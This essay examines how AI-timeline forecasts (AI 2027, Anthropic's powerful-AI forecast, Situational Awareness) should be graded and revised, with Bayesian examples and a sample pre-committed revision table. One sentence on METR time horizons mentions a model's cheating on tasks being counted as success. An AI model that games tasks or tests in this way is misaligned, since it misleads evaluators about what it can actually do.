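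If a forecaster was wrong only about timing, the intermediate milestones should appear on her revised schedule. If an outside shock delayed AI, developers unaffected by it should have stayed on course. An unmet condition is a convincing defence only if she stated it beforehand. Calling an early date the "right mistake" doesn't defend the forecast's accuracy. A forecaster who deliberately chose an early date to be safe should have told her readers, because they may have taken it for her honest estimate.

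### A famous case of doubling down

The best-known account of people clinging to a failed prediction is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and had predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, when nothing happened the group became more convinced and began seeking converts.

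*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) used newly unsealed archives to argue that nearly the opposite happened. The group had sought converts well before the date. It gave up the prophecy and dissolved soon afterwards, and Martin recanted. Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the study's climactic events. Kelly also cites studies of other religious groups in which a failed prophecy weakened recruitment or conviction.

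The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* quotes historian Aaron Gulyas, who thinks this focus on recruitment is too narrow, because Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs in general. Martin also recanted only in part, suggesting that the promised ascent might have been spiritual and conceding that nobody can predict exact dates.

The book is now poor evidence that a failed forecast makes people believe more strongly. Tetlock's more modest finding, that experts change their minds too little, doesn't depend on evidence from Martin's group.

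### Whether *AI 2027* predicted 2027

FutureSearch quotes an August 2025 post in which Kokotajlo wrote, "When AI 2027 was published my median was 2028". He has also said that 2027 was his most likely year. If 2027 passes without the events of the scenario, he can say that he never thought they were more likely than not to happen by then. Critics may reply that naming the scenario *AI 2027* amounted to predicting that year.

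Kokotajlo made that statement four months after publication. But Alexander's remark about the 80th percentile and the later medians of Lifland and the group's own model all date from April 2025, the month of publication, so the group did not invent them as an excuse once progress looked slow.

Kokotajlo's figure is less clear. In December 2025 he told a reader that his date had moved to 2029 from 2027, not from 2028. The two statements may refer to different milestones, since the December discussion was about full coding automation. FutureSearch warns that it isn't clear which outcome the forecasters meant in such remarks.

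The critics' strongest evidence is how the scenario was presented. The title names a single year, the story gives dates for its events, and its opening page called it the authors' "best guess" about the future. The later median forecasts were in companion material that far fewer people read. In November 2025 the group added a note to the scenario's website saying that 2027 had been the most likely year and that the medians were later, which suggests readers had been misunderstanding it. Wiblin says the hype around the scenario was a little ahead of what people believed. Its authors expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than in their story.

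In January 2026, Antena 3 published a Romanian report based on an article in The Guardian, with the headline *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"). The text says that 2027 was only a "most likely" estimate and that other members of the team had later dates. It also quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published. A reader who saw only the headline would think that he had withdrawn a firm prediction.

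The record supports Kokotajlo's account of what the group believed, but it also supports the critics' account of what many readers learned. Calling a year "most likely" is a weak claim in any case, since that year may have only a 20% chance of being right. Authors who put such a year in their title should print the probability next to it.

The group must also apply the same standard if it turns out to be right. Lifland and colleagues titled their November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", and "after all" credits the scenario with getting the year right. But if 2027 was only the most likely of many possible years when it looked too early, that was still true when it looked right again. The forecast gave an explosion in 2027 less than even odds, so its success would be impressive, but less so than the title suggests.

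Since November, the group's medians for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) have also been in 2027, so it can no longer use the difference between mode and median to excuse a failed forecast. If no SAR arrives by the end of 2027 and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the medians will have been wrong too.

### Did the group's revisions predict anything?

The group's revisions have a mixed record by Lakatos's criterion. The December 2025 model predicted little AI-driven acceleration before full coding automation. The group deserves credit for making a new, testable prediction, but METR's estimate for Anthropic contradicts it, which counts against the revision.

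The April 2026 revision did better. AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier because coding agents had improved faster than expected over the previous three to five months. Revenue, time horizons and METR's report then supported the change. The revision was a modest success, because the group got the direction right but badly underestimated the size of the change.

So far, the November revision has only explained a surprise after the fact, which doesn't count in its favor. But its prediction of a SAR in 2027 is new, as is the implication that the speed-up will keep growing until then.

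### Anthropic's forecast and the July 2027 deadline

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself. In a late 2025 post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt tried to state the forecast precisely enough that people could later agree whether it had failed.

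He inferred that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

- automate AI research and development completely or almost completely;
- do virtually all the remote scientific research of any one company or laboratory in most relevant fields;
- automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Greenblatt would call the forecast clearly false if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. This deadline is generous to Anthropic, since he would normally take "early 2027" to end in April. His rule doesn't cover the case where AI can automate AI research by July but not the other work.

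Anthropic's probability was also unclear. Anthropic wrote "we expect" in a blog post, but the document it submitted said that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%, and put his own probability at about 6%.

Suppose an observer thinks that the two views are equally likely to be right. Given these figures, her probability for Anthropic's view should fall from 50% to about 35% if powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, and rise to about 89% if it does. One miss therefore wouldn't discredit Anthropic's whole view of AI, as Greenblatt acknowledges, but he still wants Anthropic to admit the miss.

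He worked out what should happen before July 2027 so that he wouldn't have to wait until then. He compressed the roughly 27 months remaining on *AI 2027*'s path into 17. He also said that he himself expected progress to be three to four times slower.

| Date | Engineers' speed-up | Work that AI usually completes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two-week tasks |
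| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | Much more | All or nearly all research engineering |
| March 2027 | | Powerful AI |
| *Greenblatt's own forecast for December 2026* | *1.75 times* | *Tasks of nearly a day* |

Greenblatt committed in advance to how he would revise his forecast. If 2026 went as he expected, he would move his dates slightly later. If AI kept up with the faster path through June, he would put the chance of full automation of AI research by April 2027 at about 20% and move his median for it to around mid-2029. If progress fell in between, he would move his dates earlier, but by less.

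At the end of November 2026, the main deadline was still seven months away, and the evidence on the intermediate steps was mixed. Greenblatt had estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. The AI Futures group's estimate of the speed-up in AI progress at Anthropic is also about 70%. Together, these estimates suggest that engineers there are about ten times as fast, well beyond the fivefold speed-up on the fast path. But Redwood Research found even a fourfold gain from Mythos very unlikely. Either AI speeds up progress through something besides engineering, or at least one of the estimates is wrong.

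Task length looks closer to Greenblatt's forecast. He halves METR's 50% time horizons to get a rough figure for work inside a company. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, becomes almost six hours, or nearly a working day. Even the 71-hour estimate becomes about 36 hours, less than half of the two weeks that the fast path required by June. Someone could argue that AI had kept up with the fast path only by counting all of the model's cheating as success.

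The June condition required both a threefold speed-up and multi-week tasks. AI may have met the first requirement, but it hasn't met the second. Under Greenblatt's rule for the case in between, which fits this result best, the forecast dates should move earlier. Results on METR's tasks also support earlier dates. Greenblatt expected the trend to reach an 80% horizon of three hours at the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

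Greenblatt also predicted "AI company revenue" of around $100 billion a year by the start of May 2027. A grader can't tell from this wording whether he meant one company or several combined. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that level by July 2026, but if he meant a single company, the forecast is still open.

He doesn't mention deliberate slowdowns in his conditions, so Anthropic could use one as an excuse in July. But Lifland estimates that the company's pretraining delay sets it back only days, which would not excuse a miss of several months.

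### Conditions for reversing a verdict

People who grade forecasts can also make commitments in advance. In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Two years later, a public scorecard divided the essay into eight predictions and rated three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

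The essay predicted that open models, which anyone can download, would fade while secret methods gave American companies a lasting lead. The scorecard marks this as wrong because in mid-2026 open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen were only about three to six months behind the best closed ones. The verdict would return to "open" if the gap widened to more than about 18 months for two model generations in a row.

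That condition is good because it includes a number and a minimum duration, so one impressive closed model isn't enough to change the conclusion. It is far from being met. In August the AI Futures group estimated that Chinese models, which include the leading open ones, were about seven months behind the best American systems.

The verdict also depends on how one reads the essay. On a narrow reading, Aschenbrenner claimed only that the very best models would stay closed, and they have. The grader chose the broader reading because the essay's advice about guarding AI secrets relied on it. When a reader objected that investors clearly see an advantage in closed models, the grader defended the verdict but conceded that the margin wasn't huge. As with the title of *AI 2027*, clearer wording in the essay would have prevented much of this argument.

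The prediction of AGI by 2027 was still open at the end of November 2026. Under the scorecard's interpretation, it requires AI that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and nobody had yet shown AI carrying out research from start to finish. METR's findings make success in 2027 more plausible, but the speed-up at Anthropic came mainly from AI assisting people. The prediction of a formal government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 also still has time to come true.

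The scorecard counted revenue as behind the essay's figure of roughly $100 billion a year. Like Greenblatt's forecast, that figure could refer to the whole industry or to one company. If it meant the industry, the grade was out of date within weeks, but if it meant one company, revenue was still behind.

### A commitment written in advance

A good commitment states what would count as a delay and what would count as a different trajectory before the forecaster knows which one she will want to argue for. Take someone who accepts the AI Futures group's November estimates. AI was then speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7 times, and the extra speed of 0.7 was doubling every 3.3 months. In December 2026 she could write:

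| Part | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Indicator | How many times faster AI makes Anthropic's overall progress, as estimated by METR or another outside evaluator using the same method |
| Dates | End of April and end of October 2027 |
| Forecast | About 3.2 in April |
| Delay | Below 2.7 in April, but at least 2 in October. She keeps her account of AI research and lengthens the doubling time to fit. |
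| Different trajectory | Below 2 in October. She lowers her probability that AI research strongly feeds on itself from 70% to 28%. |
| Early arrival | Above 4 in April, or a SAR before then. She checks the measurement, then moves her dates earlier. If her model gave this less than a 10% chance, she looks for a missing cause before using it again. |
| Void | No outside estimate appears by the end of 2027, or the leading companies train no new top model for 60 days in total. |

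The October threshold is deliberately low. If the extra speed doubled every 6.6 months, half as fast as forecast, the indicator would still reach about 3.3. A value below 2 would mean a doubling time of more than 22 months, almost seven times the forecast. Describing growth that slow as the same feedback loop running late would explain very little.

The fall to 28% comes from Bayes' rule. She assumes that a reading below 2 has a 10% chance if research strongly feeds on itself, because the estimate could be badly off, and a 60% chance if it doesn't. Someone else might choose other figures, but she has to choose hers before she sees the reading.

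METR's range for Anthropic's overall speed-up in October 2026 was 1.3 to 3, so the April reading will be too uncertain to support a large revision. If the extra speed doubles every five months instead of every 3.3, the indicator will be about 2.5 in April instead of 3.2, and measurement error could easily hide that difference. She should therefore use the April reading to adjust her dates and wait until October to decide whether to abandon her account.
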